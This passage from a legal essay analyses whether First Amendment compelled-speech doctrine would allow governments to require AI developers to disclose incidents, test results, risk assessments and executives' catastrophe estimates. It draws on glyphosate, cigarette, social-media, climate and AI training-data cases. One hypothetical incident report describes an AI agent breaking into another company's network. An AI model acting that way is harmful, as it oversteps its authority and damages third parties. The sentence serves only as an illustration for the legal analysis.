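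The glyphosate case involved a scientific dispute rather than a moral one. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, a common weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. The EPA and other regulators disagreed. California added it to its Proposition 65 list, which normally leads to a cancer warning. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, blocked the warning as applied to glyphosate. The court found the warning controversial because experts were so divided, and held that it failed intermediate scrutiny because California could have spread the message itself. The state had even offered a version that mentioned the EPA's disagreement, but the majority thought this still conveyed to shoppers that the product was dangerous. Judge Mary Schroeder, dissenting, wanted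 the trial court to consider the new wording first, and objected to relying on an abortion case to decide one about product safety.

Experts disagree about AI and human extinction at least as much as they do about glyphosate, so an extinction warning drafted by the state would be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge in California. Some warnings do survive scientific disagreement, though. In 2019 the same court upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Scientists disputed the danger, but shops had to say only that radiation might exceed existing federal guidelines.

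Courts have disagreed most openly about graphic cigarette warnings. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit, based in Cincinnati, upheld Congress's decision to require them in principle. A few months later, the D.C. court rejected the nine pictures that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had chosen, one of which showed a man smoking through a hole in his throat. It considered the pictures an attempt to frighten people into quitting rather than a source of facts. The FDA tried again with 11 more realistic pictures, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, based in New Orleans, accepted them under *Zauderer*. It reasoned that a picture can be factual and upsetting at once. (A trial judge blocked them again in January 2025, because the FDA had changed the list of warnings that Congress wrote.)

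The Fifth Circuit's view is the sensible one, since any accurate description of a mass killing will upset people. But that view helps only if the disclosure is factual.

### Reports that ask for a judgment

Some recent California laws required companies to analyse a problem and report their views on it. The closest examples all reached the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

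*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they handled hate speech, disinformation, extremism and similar content, including whether and how they defined each category. The state planned to publish the reports. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because the law made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in categories the state had chosen. The reporting requirement failed strict scrutiny. However, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

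*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a report much more like an AI safety report. Before launching an online feature that children were likely to use, a company had to assess how the feature might harm them, write a plan to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state, even though the reports were confidential, because companies had to "opine on" whether content was harmful to children.

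The court also said that requiring companies to measure and report certain other risks from their services might be unobjectionable, a remark that could be very useful to AI regulators. It objected to this law because the law dealt with the risk of children seeing speech the state disliked, which is a different kind of risk from a model helping someone make a plague.

The climate cases make that remark less reassuring. California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

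The trial judge, Otis Wright, let both requirements go ahead in August 2025. Alston & Bird (2025) reported that he applied the lenient test to the emissions reports but intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports, because an assessment of how future events will affect a company is "more than factual information". On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel partly reversed him.

| What companies must report | Test | Result for now |
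|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions, and those from energy they buy | Intermediate | Probably constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate risks to their business | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |

A company's own emissions are facts about its operations, and the judges compared disclosing them to product warnings for investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges also credited evidence that the rule might work, from studies in which this kind of mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

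The majority treated the risk reports differently. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. The majority considered these predictions and judgments value-laden opinions on a contested political subject. It thought the state could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions.

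This ruling decided whether to block the laws during the lawsuit, so the trial court still has to decide the case itself, and the full appeals court or the Supreme Court could intervene. Until one of them does, anyone drafting a California law on AI risk assessments has to take the ruling into account.

### The first challenge to an AI transparency law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compels speech. Swift (2026) called the suit the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. xAI compares its data to the recipe for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the summary to a list of ingredients.

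Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 in March. He thought the training-data summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

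Nobody is known to have challenged SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad victory for xAI in its lawsuit over AB 2013 could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief supporting California, likened the lawsuit to an existential risk because it is unlikely to go wrong but would be very bad if it did.

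Even a victory for California might not protect SB 53 completely. AB 2013 covers systems that are "publicly available to Californians" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026), so Bernal could point to customers choosing between products. SB 53 also covers models that only a developer's own staff use, and those models have no customers.

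xAI has also sued Colorado over a law on AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and housing. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that this complaint, too, includes a claim about compelled speech.

### Four possible laws

Suppose a state passed four separate laws, each of which made developers disclose something different about catastrophic risk.

| The developer must | Closest precedent | Likely test in the Ninth Circuit | The state's prospects |
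|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | A company's own emissions | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Good |
| Publish its test results | A company's own emissions, training data | Intermediate | Fairly good |
| Publish its risk assessment | Climate-risk reports | Possibly strict | Doubtful |
| Publish its chief executive's probability of catastrophe | Climate-risk reports, the flag salute | Strict | Poor |

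A developer that reports an incident states a fact about its own operations, such as "On Tuesday one of our agents broke into another company's network." It needn't say whether the break-in was alarming. The developer could object that the agent was a research model with no customers, which weakens the link to any sale, but investors would want to know about a break-in at least as much as about emissions.

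A test score is a fact, but someone has to choose the test and decide what the score means. A law that makes a developer publish the results of tests it ran anyway should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. If the state instead picks a test that half the field considers meaningless and makes the developer announce that its model "failed", the requirement looks more like the glyphosate warning. The Berkeley ordinance suggests a safer wording, in which the developer reports that a score exceeded a published threshold and leaves readers to draw conclusions.

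To say how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster, a developer has to predict what terrorists will attempt, whether safeguards will hold, and how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. These predictions are uncertain and concern a subject that politicians argue about, which is roughly what the Ninth Circuit disliked in SB 261. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and that requirement is therefore probably the part of the law most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

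The state would have reasonable answers. The assessment concerns physical danger from the developer's own product, while SB 261 concerned outside threats to the company. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own methods. And a law could require only assessments that a developer had already made and relied on. The estimate in "We approved this model after estimating a 2% risk" is an opinion, but the sentence states a fact about a past decision, much like a description of the existing moderation policies in *X Corp.*

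**The chief executive's probability.** None of those answers works well here. The number is one person's opinion, and he may not have formed one. If he has, it probably covers AI as a whole and so depends on what rivals and governments do. The Ninth Circuit wouldn't even let California demand figures for suppliers' emissions, partly because companies would have had to guess at them.

Preventing mass death is a compelling government interest, but under strict scrutiny the state must also show that the law is narrowly tailored. Nobody has shown that publishing executives' risk estimates makes AI safer, so the state has no equivalent of the emissions studies to cite. The company's lawyers would also argue that compulsion is unnecessary because several leaders, including Dario Amodei, have given their estimates voluntarily.

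### What governments can still demand

Securities law already compels much of the speech that the Ninth Circuit found objectionable. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe what might go wrong, including future lawsuits and regulation, and courts haven't treated these risk factors as a violation of its conscience. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the communications that government can regulate without violating the First Amendment.

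In 2023 the Fifth Circuit accepted under *Zauderer* an SEC requirement that companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, although it rejected the rule on other grounds. A reason for buying shares is a state of mind, so the ruling offers some support for making a developer disclose the forecast behind a decision to launch.

The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* similarly argued that the risk disclosures in California's climate laws protect investors and don't force companies to express opinions. The Ninth Circuit majority evidently wasn't persuaded about SB 261. The D.C. court had also refused to relax its review of the conflict-minerals statement, because the requirement's purpose was humanitarian even though it appeared in a securities statute. Courts would be just as suspicious of a law labeled as investor protection but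 really meant to warn humanity.

Reports that go only to regulators are easier to defend, because a company that explains itself to an official isn't delivering the government's message to the public. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to confidentially disclosing its holdings to the SEC, partly because only the SEC would receive the information. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected drug makers' First Amendment challenge to an Oregon law that requires them to report price increases, and the factors that contributed to them, to a state agency. *NetChoice* shows that confidentiality isn't a complete defence, but the judges there objected to what companies had to assess.

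A regulator may be able to publish some of what it receives. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court said that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself. A federal AI office could likewise collect developers' forecasts and publish a summary under its own name. Anthropic or OpenAI would then be free to say that the office had misunderstood them.

The First Amendment gives the government more room to punish false statements than to compel true ones. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers had kept 85% of what they raised for a veterans' charity, and Illinois alleged that they had told donors most of the money would go to the veterans. The Court unanimously let the state sue for fraud, although under *Riley* fundraisers still don't have to volunteer the percentage they keep.

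The same distinction protects most of SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which a chief executive can obey by saying nothing.

But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor, because a lie doesn't lose all constitutional protection merely for being a lie. SB 53's ban isn't confined to sales or investment. If California fined a company over something its chief executive said in a debate about AI policy, the company would argue that this was political speech. A court might then read the ban to cover only statements that could mislead customers, investors or officials.

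Congress can also subpoena an individual executive to find out what he thinks. The First Amendment applies to congressional questioning, but in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a teacher who had refused to tell a committee whether he was a Communist, reasoning that the inquiry served a valid legislative purpose. A committee considering a bill to regulate AI could ask the head of an AI company how likely he thinks his industry is to kill people, which is much less intrusive than asking about his political affiliation.
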